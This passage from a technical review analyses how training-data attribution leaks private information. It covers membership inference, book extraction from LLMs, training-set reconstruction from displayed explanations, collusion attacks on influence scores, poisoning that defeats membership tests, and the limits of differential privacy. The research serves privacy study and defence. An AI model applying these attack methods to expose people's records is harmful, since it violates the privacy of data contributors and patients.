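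Other work uses scores for individual records to predict whose data is at risk. *Why Train More?* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, a record's memorisation score is a lower bound on an attacker's success against it. *SHAPR* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2021) used nearest-neighbour Shapley values as a risk score for each record and found that they effectively predicted vulnerability to membership attacks on ten datasets. Removing the riskiest records did not necessarily make the remaining ones safer.

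Membership inference and attribution still serve different purposes. A developer who calculates attribution already knows that the diary was in the training set and wants to measure its effect, usually on other outputs. An attacker wants to know whether the diary was in the training set at all. If the standard deviation in the diary example were 1.2 instead of 0.2, the self-influence would still be 0.6, but the same target loss of 2.1 would give a ratio of only 1.09. The developer could still measure the effect by averaging over many training runs, but the attacker would have only the one released model and couldn't average away its randomness.

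A model can reveal a document's content even when the document's self-influence is low. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* that near-duplicates greatly reduce a text's self-influence, but that the model can still come close to reproducing the text.

### Membership tests on language models

Some membership tests for language models require less computation because they use no reference models, and researchers have reported AUCs of around 0.8 for them. But many of those studies compared older text from the training set with newer text from outside it, so a test could succeed by detecting differences in date. In fairer comparisons, these tests often barely beat guessing. The tests may have been too weak, or large language models may reveal little about membership.

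Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried to settle this by running LiRA at a much larger scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. For the main comparison, they trained each model once on each document, using about 20 tokens per parameter, or over 20 billion tokens for the largest model. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC stayed below 0.7.

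| Parameters in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

More computation would probably not have helped much, since doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The researchers had expected roughly equal figures for models of different sizes and were surprised to find that the results varied with no steady trend. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million documents, however, the larger ones revealed more. These results make it hard to extrapolate to today's largest models.

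The attack worked better when a model trained on the same data more than once. Against a 44-million-parameter model, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data, but 0.744 when the model trained twice on half as much data. For a 140-million-parameter model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Fine-tuning a model over several passes on a small private collection is therefore likely to leak more than these one-pass figures suggest. Longer documents and those used late in training also tended to be easier to detect.

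Few outsiders could train 128 reference models comparable to a commercial model, let alone match the developer's data and methods. Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. The results don't rule out better attacks. Guaranteeing protection against those would require a mathematical limit such as differential privacy.

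### Whether averages hide exposed people

A low AUC can hide serious harm to a few people. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty, yet its AUC would be only about 0.51. The documents that LiRA flags most confidently are therefore more informative than its average performance.

Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 documents LiRA rated most likely to be members for the 140-million-parameter model were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so a random 1,000 would have included about 500. If only a tenth of the candidates had been members, only about 22% of the list would have been members at the same error rates. LiRA did not reliably identify even a small group of members, at least for this model.

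Earlier tests on classifiers suggested a greater privacy risk, but some of their conditions favoured the attacker. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on image and purchase-record classifiers. They trained the classifiers with standard methods that limit how closely a model fits its training data, and set LiRA's threshold without using the target model's own membership labels. They also assumed that at most 10% of the candidate records were in the training data. Under these conditions, the share of flagged records that really were in the training data often fell from nearly 100% to far less.

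The records that LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed a lot from one run to the next, although its overall ranking of records was more stable. A developer therefore can't run the attack once, remove the flagged people's records and assume that everyone else is safe. Jebreel and colleagues suggest using the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data as a warning sign. This ratio takes less computation than LiRA and closely tracked LiRA's success.

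*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* goes further and concludes that membership attacks on classifiers are weak threats. It sets five conditions for a real threat:

- The training data could reveal something sensitive about a person.
- The model doesn't overfit, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data.
- The model is accurate enough that someone might deploy it.
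- At least 95% of the flagged records are members when only 10% of candidates are.
- The attack costs much less than training the model.

The fourth condition requires a true-positive rate at least 171 times the false-positive rate. In Carlini and colleagues' tests at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only the 100-category image classifier met this condition, with a ratio of 276, compared with 84 for the 10-category classifier and 14 for the language model. At a stricter rate of 0.001%, LiRA found fewer members, but both image classifiers met the condition, with ratios of about 2,200 for the 10-category classifier and 11,200 for the 100-category one. The language model did not, with a ratio of 90. The attack fails the fifth condition in every case because it required training 256 reference models. The 100-category classifier also fails the second condition because it was 100% accurate on its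 training images but only 60% accurate on new ones.

The review makes a good case against using these attacks as the main measure of privacy risk, but its conditions for harm are strict. An employer or insurer might act on a 70% chance that someone's record came from an addiction clinic. The review also argues that nobody can be certain of a person's hidden attribute unless the data covers a whole population, since someone else might match the known details. That argument is weaker for a long personal document, which may match only one person.

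### Extraction

Extraction recovers the training text itself. In the standard test, a researcher gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Because models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, some researchers instead calculate the probability that the model will produce the whole continuation. Even if the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of getting all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

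In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 14 models, using passages from throughout 200 books. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of a few, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book when given only the opening words.

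Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, with mixed results. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 that recovered about 77% of the same Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. Across all eleven copyrighted books and four models tested, most attempts recovered 10% or less. Those models are now more than a year old, and the results don't show how well newer safeguards work.

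Membership inference and extraction can expose different contributors. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA, a membership inference attack, ranked highest, 713 were in the training data, but Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An unusual document can leave a detectable trace even if the model can't repeat it. A widely copied text can be easy to extract although each copy has little self-influence.

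These results give a baseline for judging how much attribution reveals. If a large model was trained only once on an ordinary document, among millions of others, an outsider can learn little from the model alone about whether the developer used that document. A published attribution result that names the document would then be the source of almost everything readers learn about its use. For a famous book that anyone can extract from the model, the same result would confirm what people could already find out, though it could still reveal how much the book affected the model or earned for its author.

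### Membership tests as evidence

Some contributors want to expose the use of their data. Authors and publishers, for example, could offer a membership test as evidence that a developer trained on their work. But Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the 2025 US ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. A rights holder without such documents or admissions would need other proof.

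Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object that nobody can establish such a test's false-positive rate for a commercial model. That rate is the chance that the test would come out positive if the model had trained on everything except the disputed work. Measuring it directly would mean retraining the model without that work, but the accuser doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the retraining anyway.

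The usual substitutes also have problems. Articles published after the model's training ended differ from the work in age as well as in membership in the training data. Unpublished drafts avoid that problem, but publishing a work changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have published a book about "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novel would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles.

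It can also be unclear what counts as a member of the training set. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. A developer could easily use this to challenge an auditor in court. One response is to count a document as a member if the training set contains anything close enough to it, such as a paraphrase.

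Mangaokar and colleagues show that tests can fail even under this looser definition, because someone can plant misleading text in public sources that developers collect. An author could publish text that falls just outside the agreed definition but still makes the test flag their novel, then sue a developer who never used the novel. Someone could also change a single training document, replacing one close match with another so that the target document still counts as a member but the test misses it. In experiments on fine-tuned models, poisoning made several tests much less accurate than guessing. The researchers also prove a trade-off between a test's accuracy on clean data and its resistance to poisoning, so a more accurate test would not necessarily solve the problem.

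Developers could also weaken membership tests by training on paraphrases. When Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on paraphrased texts, the performance of nine membership tests fell sharply, although some signal remained in certain cases. They conclude that these tests are not sufficient evidence on their own.

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of proof that a model trained on particular data. For example, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online, then rank the model's loss on that number against its loss on every other number the publisher could have drawn. If the model did not train on the number, and nobody else repeated it, the chance that its loss is among the k lowest of M possible numbers is at most k/M. Counting a rank in the lowest 1% as proof therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. This method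 can't help with a book already in circulation, and a developer might delete the numbers when cleaning the data.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) also plants marks in advance and fixes the false-positive rate at 1%. With a 7-billion-parameter model and an injection rate of 10%, it detected the marks 73.4% of the time, so a positive result is about 73 times as likely if the developer used the marked data as if it did not. The paper presents this as strong evidence for a court, but the strength of the case would still depend on the other evidence. If the owner tested many models and only 1% of them had used the data, about 43% of the positive results would be correct.

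For text without planted marks, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing it with similar text that the model cannot have seen. The tester calculates how likely the model is to generate the disputed passage and each of N unseen passages, and then computes

p = (1 + number of unseen passages at least as likely as the disputed one) / (N + 1).

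If the disputed passage ranks above all 99 unseen passages, p is 0.01. Claiming memorisation only when p is at most 0.01 keeps the false-positive rate to at most 1%, provided the unseen passages are comparable. This answers Zhang and colleagues' objection only where good matches exist. For example, a famous novel that thousands of websites quote has no obvious match among books published last month.

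Other methods limit a different kind of error or test more data at once. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) limits the expected share of flagged documents that were not in the training data, which suits an auditor who checks many documents at once. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a whole dataset instead of a single document. It fine-tunes the model on part of the dataset and measures how much the model's answers change, using only its text output. The paper reports good detection at a 5% false-positive rate, but at that rate an auditor would still wrongly accuse one in 20 developers who had not used the dataset.

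Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as proof that a passage was in the training data, if the passage is long enough to rule out coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper and colleagues show why short matches are unreliable. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly 7.54% of the time. The rate was 1.84% for comparable passages outside its training data, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text.

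Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a paper that current and prospective plaintiffs had asked Cooper about citing in court. The paper reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned models, but that figure can't show how much of a book a model memorised. It includes matches as short as five words, pooled from about 100 times as much generated text as there was in the book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, and the researchers did not run the same procedure on books the models had never seen. Cooper still accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction.

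## What attribution results reveal about contributors

Someone who can only query a large language model usually learns little about whether an ordinary document was in its training data. Attribution results can reveal more, for example when a developer displays influential documents, gives contributors scores that depend on other people's data, or ranks documents by self-influence.

Comparing the same attacker with and without the attribution result is the fair way to measure the added leak. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, recommend this after reviewing 25 attacks that use explanations of a model's behaviour. Many of those attacks also changed other parts of the method. One attack on image classifiers reached an AUC of about 0.92 using explanations, but a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks.

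### Displayed documents

If a service displays a training document to explain an answer, anyone who sees it learns that the document was in the training set. An attacker can check whether a particular person's record was in the training set by submitting it as a query and seeing whether the service lists it among the most influential records. This often works because a training record tends to strongly affect the model's prediction for that same record. A match proves membership, whereas a membership inference test such as LiRA can be wrong.

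Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tried this on logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. They used 2,000 hospital records, 2,000 census records labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000, and 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, which a neural network had converted into features. They measured each record's influence exactly by retraining the model without it. The table gives the share of training records that appeared in the explanation of their own prediction.

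| Data | Top 1 shown | Top 5 shown | Top 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Hospital records | 33% | 63% | 75% |

With larger training sets, the share fell slowly but the number of people exposed rose.

A comparison suggests that most of this leak came from displaying the records rather than from the model. *WaKA* (Mesana, Bénesse and colleagues, 2024) reports that LiRA, run against logistic regression trained on census data from the same source, was right 51.2% of the time, when guessing would be right 50%. An attacker who called a record a member only if it appeared in its own top five would be right about 60% of the time, with no false positives. The comparison is inexact because the *WaKA* experiments used far more census records for training, which makes each one harder to detect.

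Many training records did not appear in the explanations of the model's predictions on those same records, because other records had larger effects. When a training document is also the query, the two gradients in its influence score point the same way, but another document with a much longer gradient can still score higher.

Some methods, such as TrackStar, scale every gradient to the same length so that long gradients don't dominate the results, but this removes that protection and could expose more contributors. The dot product of two gradients of equal length is largest when they point in the same direction, so no document can score higher than an exact copy of the query. If a developer let outsiders choose the text to attribute, an attacker could paste in a whole document and expect to see it at or near the top of the results if it was in the training set.

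### Why rare records suffer most

Shokri and colleagues also compared groups within each dataset, again with the top five records shown.

| Data | Group | Share of the data | Share of the group revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | All | 100% | 24% |
| Photographs | Birds | 0.6% | 84% |
| Photographs | Lionfish | 1% | 31% |
| Hospital records | All | 100% | 63% |
| Hospital records | Aged 0 to 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
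| Hospital records | Asian American | 0.6% | 70% |
| Hospital records | African American | 19% | 66% |
| Census records | All | 100% | 21% |
| Census records | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 40% |
| Census records | Black | 10% | 16% |
| Census records | Aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |

The 100% for young children is alarming, but it rests on only about four children in each training set (0.2% of 2,000 records). The figure for birds is easier to explain. Some photographs labeled "fish" showed another animal eating one. The model had few similar photographs to learn from, so its prediction for each one depended heavily on having that photograph in the training set. Removing a typical photograph of a fish changes little because hundreds of others have a similar effect.

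People are most at risk when a model cannot predict their records from everyone else's, not simply when they are rare. Young people were a small group in the census data but were almost never revealed. Only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 in the full dataset earned more than $50,000, and none of the three was in a training set. The model could predict a low income from age alone, so it did not depend on any one young person's record. A teenager with a high income would probably have been much easier to expose.

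This creates a conflict for audits. Regulators may ask for explanations to protect minorities from biased models, but Shokri and colleagues point out that the same explanations can expose the minorities in the training data.

### Reconstructing the training set

An attacker who has no particular records to check can still try to collect as many training records as possible from the explanations. Random queries work badly because a few records dominate the explanations. One photograph was in the top five for about 1,069 of the 1,800 training photographs, while about 1,364 were in no photograph's top five, not even their own. Shokri and colleagues recovered less than 2% of the photographs and about 3% of the hospital records with 1,000 random queries that each returned ten records.

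They then designed an attack that avoids the records it has already found. The attacker needs to see influence scores as well as records, and must be free to submit any list of feature values. For logistic regression, the steps are:

1. Submit a random query. The service displays the most influential record and its score.
2. Submit slightly different queries that bring up the same record. The changes in its score show how removing it would change the model.
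3. Find the queries for which removing the record would leave the prediction unchanged. The record has no influence on any of these.
4. Submit one of those queries, so that the service displays a different record. Then repeat the process, using only queries on which all the records found so far have no influence.

Each record the attack finds removes one dimension from the space of usable queries. With three features, for example, the queries on which one record has no influence form a plane, and those on which two records have no influence form a line. The attack therefore runs out of usable queries after finding about as many records as there are features.

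The attack recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs, which had 2,048 features each. It recovered only about 92 of the 2,000 census records, which had 104 features each, and about 81 of the 2,000 hospital records, which had 127. Submitting each displayed record as the next query worked better for those two datasets. From most starting points, this recovered slightly more than the largest group of records that led to one another. That group averaged 167 records in the census data and 228 in the hospital data.

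The attack recovered nearly all of the photographs, but under conditions that favored the attacker. It used about one query per feature for each record, or roughly 3.7 million queries for the photographs. A service could refuse that many queries or hide the exact scores. Neither step would protect someone whose record the attacker already has, because checking whether that record was in the training data takes one query and no scores.

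### Scores that depend on other people's data

Even if a developer displayed no documents and gave each contributor only their own score, that score would still depend on everyone else's data. In the four-number set, the contributor of the 10 can use its effect, −1.67, to work out that the other three numbers have a mean of 3.33 and so add up to 10. If they also know that two of these numbers are 2 and 4, the third must be 4. As before, this leak comes from the score only if the model's output is secret.

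A Shapley value can also reveal a duplicate. In the earlier example, the identical documents A and A′ are worth 6 whether one or both are included. If A's contributor has tested the document and expects a score of 6, they can infer from a score of 3 that someone else probably supplied the same thing. That might only mean that a website had copied a published article, but if the document is a confidential report, a colleague could have leaked it.

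The membership attack in *Threshold KNN-Shapley* uses the same effect. The attacker has a copy of someone's record, submits it as their own data and receives its KNN-Shapley score. With one test item and K = 1, suppose the copy is the nearest training item, followed by an item with the wrong label and then one with the correct label. The copy scores 5/6, or 0.83, as in the earlier example. If the target's record is also in the dataset, the two copies split that score and get 5/12 each, or 0.42.

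A real attacker does not know the rest of the data, so they cannot calculate these two scores exactly. They draw 32 random samples of similar data and calculate the copy's score in each, with and without the target's record. They then check whether the score they received better matches the scores with the record or those without it, as LiRA does with losses.

The researchers tested the attack on nine datasets, using 200 members and 200 non-members for each, with eight values of K. The AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.765. Of the 72 combinations, 3 reached 0.7 and 29 were below 0.55. With so few records, chance could move an AUC up or down by about 0.06, so many of these results are indistinguishable from guessing. The rest of the data often changed the attacker's score as much as the target's record did. The researchers present the attack as a proof of concept and expect that better ones are possible.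 Against a variant of KNN-Shapley that counts all neighbours within a fixed distance, the same attack reached an AUC of 0.80.

These figures do not measure how much the scores help an attacker who can also query the classifier. Mesana and colleagues attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers directly with LiRA on four datasets and got AUCs between 0.61 and 0.81 when K was 1. An attacker with that access might gain little from the scores. The scores matter more if the classifier is private and contributors see only their payments.

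### Collusion and repeated queries

Contributors can learn more by pooling their scores. One attacker can do the same by submitting several records, perhaps under different names.

Suppose a model multiplies each of two features by its own parameter, adds the results, and uses squared error as its loss. Ann's features are 1 and 0, Ben's are 0 and 1, and Cara's are 2 and 3. The model doesn't predict any of their values exactly. Ann and Ben know the model's parameters and know that there is one other contributor.

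Training ends where the three gradients sum to zero, so Ann and Ben can calculate Cara's gradient from the model and their own records. Her gradient is a multiple of her features, so they can learn the ratio of those features, 2 to 3, but not their values.

Influence scores supply the missing information because they depend on the total curvature. Here, that is a two-by-two table with three different entries. On her own, Ann can ask for her record's influence on two outputs, which gives her two equations for three unknowns. If Ben shares his scores for the same outputs, they can recover the whole table:

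| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Feature 2 | 12 | 20 |

Ann's record accounts for 2 of the 10, and Ben's for 2 of the 20. That leaves 8, 12, 12 and 18, which are twice the products of Cara's features. Her features must be 2 and 3, or −2 and −3. They and her gradient also reveal the value that the model was trained to predict for her, again apart from its sign. In this case, the scores add the rest of her record to the ratio that the model leaks.

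Nobody could recover the whole curvature table of a large model. With a million parameters, the table would have about 500 billion different entries. But an attacker who only wants to know whether one document was in the training set has a much easier problem.

Changes in a score can also reveal what another contributor did. If the contributor of A′ withdraws and the developer retrains the model, A's score rises from 3 to 6. A's contributor then knows that someone withdrew a copy, even if the developer never announced it. This is a differencing attack like the one on Mr. X's medical data, except that the attacker waits for the dataset to change instead of choosing two queries.

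Fu and colleagues warn that repeating queries, comparing models and combining results from many test examples can increase how much attribution results leak about contributors. Adding a little random noise to each score may not help, because if the noise is fresh each time, averaging 100 answers to the same query cuts it to a tenth.

People other than contributors might also misuse scores. *ZK-Value* (2026), which describes a system for data markets, considers buyers who use scores to infer what is in the data and operators who leak contributors' scores.

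### Self-influence rankings

Developers can rank documents by self-influence, which is the effect of training on a document on the model's loss on that same document. Mislabelled or unusual documents often score high, so the ranking helps developers find them. It could also help an attacker choose whom to target.

How much the ranking reveals depends on what it covers. If it lists only training documents, readers already know they were all in the training set, and the ranking also shows which are unusual. A hospital might instead rank all its patients' records before choosing which to use for training. That list wouldn't show whose records the hospital used, but it would show an attacker which patients a membership test is most likely to expose.

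Mesana and colleagues tested this link on nearest-neighbour classifiers, using images, film reviews, census records and bank marketing records. They ran LiRA against every training record and compared its success with two measures of self-influence. Self-Shapley is a record's Shapley value for its own prediction. Self-WaKA measures how far adding a record shifts the losses on that record across the classifiers that could be built from subsets of the data.

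LiRA's success rose with both measures on all four datasets. The rise was gradual for the film reviews, but for the bank records LiRA did little better than guessing on the lower 70% of the self-WaKA ranking, and its success rose steeply after that.

The two measures ranked records almost identically, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 when K was 1 and 0.93 to 0.99 when K was 5. The paper cites these correlations as evidence that self-influence predicts the success of attacks, but they only compare the two measures with each other. The evidence for the link is the rise in LiRA's success, which the paper shows with curves but no correlation.

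When Mesana and colleagues used only self-influence scores to guess which records a particular classifier had trained on, the average AUC was close to 0.5, about chance. The scores describe a record's effect across many possible classifiers, not whether this one used it. A version of WaKA that also used the classifier's actual loss did about as well as LiRA, a membership inference attack. An attacker would therefore use the scores to choose targets and then test the model itself.

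The records with the highest self-influence are not always the most valuable. In an experiment on artificial data, records with high self-Shapley values lay on the boundary between two classes, while those that helped most in predicting other items tended to lie further from it. On the real datasets, the records that reduced accuracy the most were also highly exposed. A contributor could therefore earn nothing and still face a high privacy risk.

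Removing the most exposed people does not reliably protect those who remain. Mesana and colleagues removed the 10% of records with the highest self-WaKA values and reran LiRA, with K set to 1.

| Data | AUC before removal | AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Bank records | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Images | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Film reviews | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Nicholas Carlini and others had found a similar pattern in neural networks and named it the "onion effect", because removing one layer of exposed records can expose another. A record may be safe only because a similar, more unusual one is also in the data.

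### From small models to language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of how much a language model's attribution scores help an attacker identify its training documents. The attacks that Oksuz and colleagues list, from a search that ran to August 2026, used images, tables, graphs and sensor data, and none targeted a language model. The one attack based on self-influence needed access to the model and its training process, which an outsider would not normally have.

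Some of the small-model results should carry over to larger models. Displaying a training document reveals that it was in the training set, whatever the model's size. In a larger training set, each document is less likely to appear in the top five for any one question, but a service that answers millions of questions also displays far more documents.

The leak from private scores is probably weaker in large models, except for near-duplicates. One document among millions barely changes the score of an unrelated one. A close copy can change it a lot, but the web is full of copies, so a low score may show only that someone supplied similar text. The attacker would also need to estimate what the score should have been by calculating attribution on a comparable model and dataset. Few people could do that for a commercial language model.

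Self-influence rankings may also be less useful to an attacker. Mesana and colleagues found a weaker link when they used self-WaKA values from a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict which records logistic regression would expose. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that the chance of correctly identifying a language model's training document varied with the order of the data and the particular model. The average standard deviation was 0.143, enough to change many predictions from "member" to "non-member". A ranking from one training run could therefore poorly predict whom the next run exposes.

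Fine-tuning on a small private collection is closest to the conditions in these experiments. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on 2,000 patient notes has as few records as Shokri and colleagues' hospital dataset, and some of its patients will have no close match. But the fine-tuned model may already reveal a lot without attribution scores. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces an attack on fine-tuned models that works without training any model and takes only two model runs per document. The attack did better than earlier ones in most of the cases tested, and the paper concludes that fine-tuned models pose a substantially greater privacy risk than researchers had thought. Attribution scores might then add less, though displaying a patient's note would still prove that it was in the training data.

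*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated a stage of training for the open model OLMo 2 and added one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Matching the documents prevents an attacker from succeeding just by noticing a difference in date or style. Researchers could use the same design to test directly whether attribution scores help an attacker, by giving one attacker only the model and another the model plus the scores, then comparing how often each picks the added document. They would need to test private scores, published scores and displayed documents separately, and report results for unusual documents as well as the average.

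### When the documents are already public

Much of the text in a language model's training data comes from public web pages. Showing one of these pages in an attribution result reveals that the developer used it, which is unlikely to harm someone who wrote an encyclopaedia article or a news report. The greater risk comes from what the result links to the page.

Attribution results can link a document to the person who wrote it. Suppose someone writes a blog about living with HIV under a pseudonym and a professional blog under their real name. Both are public, but readers don't know that the same person writes them. If a developer publishes one combined score for each person it pays and lists the documents included in that score, readers learn who wrote the HIV blog. They would not learn this from separate scores for each document.

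Attribution can also link a contributor to a sensitive output, as when STRIDE linked a legal brief to a defiant answer. If a chatbot explains how to poison someone and an attribution service lists a toxicologist's public lecture notes as influential, readers may blame the toxicologist, even if the notes contain nothing harmful.

A document may also have stopped being public since the developer collected it. Someone who deleted an old forum post about an eating disorder may reasonably expect that strangers will no longer see it. A service that displays the stored text would show it to them again, possibly beside an answer on the same subject.

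Private reports to contributors can create these connections too. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that use an explanation prepared for one person, after an attacker steals or intercepts it or the person shares it. An attacker could use a royalty statement in the same way if it lists an author's documents, the answers they influenced and the amount each one earned. Limiting how often people can query the attribution service would not protect the author once the statement had leaked.

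## Why differential privacy conflicts with attribution

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on these leaks by ensuring that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. A developer can apply it when training the model, when releasing attribution scores, or both. Using it in training limits what the model reveals, but also shrinks the effects that attribution tries to measure. Applying it to the released scores adds noise to them without changing those effects.

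### What private training limits

Suppose a developer trains a model with pure ε-differential privacy, meaning that δ is zero, and measures its loss on a test question on a scale from 0 to 1. Private training uses random noise, so the loss varies from run to run. Let L be the loss after training on all the data, and L₋ the loss after training without one document. For any threshold a, removing the document can multiply the probability that the loss exceeds a by at most e^ε. The expected loss is the sum of these probabilities over all thresholds, so the same factor limits it:

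E[L₋] = ∫₀¹ Pr(L₋ > a) da ≤ e^ε ∫₀¹ Pr(L > a) da = e^ε E[L].

If ε is 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.3, removing any one document can raise the expected loss by at most 0.032, to 0.332. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this argument to bound the damage an attacker can do by corrupting a few training records. If δ is not zero, the limit on the expected loss rises by at most δ.

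Removing k documents applies the factor k times, which gives e^(kε). For ten documents the factor is 2.72, which limits the rise in expected loss to 0.52. Applying the same argument to 1 − L lowers that limit to 0.44. A contributor with ten documents could therefore have a visible effect even though no single document does. By the same reasoning, an attacker would have to change at least seven records to double the expected loss.

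These limits are upper bounds, and real effects may be much smaller. Ma and colleagues designed attacks to do as much damage as possible to privately trained models, but the attacks did less damage than the theoretical limit allows.

Private training also limits self-influence. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) measures how much more often a classifier labels an example correctly when that example is in its training set. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the difference is at most e^ε − 1 + δ, or about 0.105 when ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible.

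This limit reduces accuracy most on rare kinds of data, where a model may have only one example to learn from. In the paper's artificial problem with ten labels and 5,000 subgroups, a few common and most rare, capping the difference at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error rate with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. Someone who supplied the only documents about a rare disease might expect a large leave-one-out effect, but private training would make that effect small by preventing the model from learning much from any one of those documents.

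Developers often accept a weaker guarantee than ε = 0.1. Google DeepMind's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of training text. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained privately at the time. At ε = 2, with an expected loss of 0.3, the limit on one sequence's effect is about 0.6, which still allows a large effect.

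Tests can find much less leakage than the guarantee allows. Google's tests found no detectable memorisation in VaultGemma, but Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that those tests probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised. A passage that appears in many sequences is also less protected, because the factor in the guarantee grows with each copy.

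### Scores from one trained model

The limits on expected loss apply to averages over the randomness in training, not to every score a developer could compute on one finished model.

The set 2, 4, 4 and 10 shows the difference. If every number must lie between 0 and 10, removing one of the four can move the mean by at most 2.5. The developer adds random noise to the mean. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, and has an average size of 25. For sets of three or four numbers, this gives ε = 2.5/25 = 0.1.

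Now suppose the developer studies whether the output exceeds 4. It does in about 52% of runs with the 10 in the set and 49% without it, so the average effect is small. If the developer repeats each run with the same noise and removes only the 10, the answer changes from yes to no in about 3% of runs and stays the same in the rest. In those 3%, the 10 has the largest effect possible. The guarantee makes such runs rare, but it does not reduce the effect when one occurs.

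Another reason gradient scores need separate protection is that computing them reuses the private data. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states that further calculations on a differentially private output keep its guarantee, but this holds only if they do not use the private data again. An influence function uses that data to compute both the document's gradient and the curvature.

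Scores from a privately trained model can still contain a lot of information. Fu and colleagues trained a small image classifier, with about 600,000 parameters, on correctly labelled images and then gave 10% of those images wrong labels. Using attribution scores to find the mislabelled images worked only slightly less well when training was private. The scores therefore remain useful for debugging, but a developer can't assume they are safe to publish just because the model is.

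### Noise for the worst case

To release a number privately, a developer adds noise in proportion to the number's global sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the number in any possible dataset. If the noise is Laplace, its average size is the global sensitivity divided by ε.

Fu and colleagues point out that a leave-one-out effect is a local sensitivity, the change in a model's behaviour when one record is removed from the developer's actual dataset. This effect cannot exceed the behaviour's global sensitivity, so at ε = 0.1 the noise needed to release the behaviour is, on average, at least ten times as large as any document's effect on it.

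Releasing the score itself is also a problem, because the score depends on other people's data. In the four-number set, the effect of the 10 is −1.67. If the set were 0, 0, 10 and 10, each 10 would again have an effect of −1.67, but removing one would change the other's effect to −3.33. One person can thus change another's score by 1.67, as much as the score itself. Even at ε = 1, the noise would be as large, on average, as the score.

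For influence functions on neural networks, the worst case is much harder to limit. Fu and colleagues scored 100 training images for their influence on one test image, using the digit-reading network described earlier, where most of the curvatures were close to zero. Nearly all the scores were close to zero, but a few were far larger. Some were around 10 and others around 0.00001, a millionfold difference. The inverse Hessian causes this by magnifying gradients that point in nearly flat directions.

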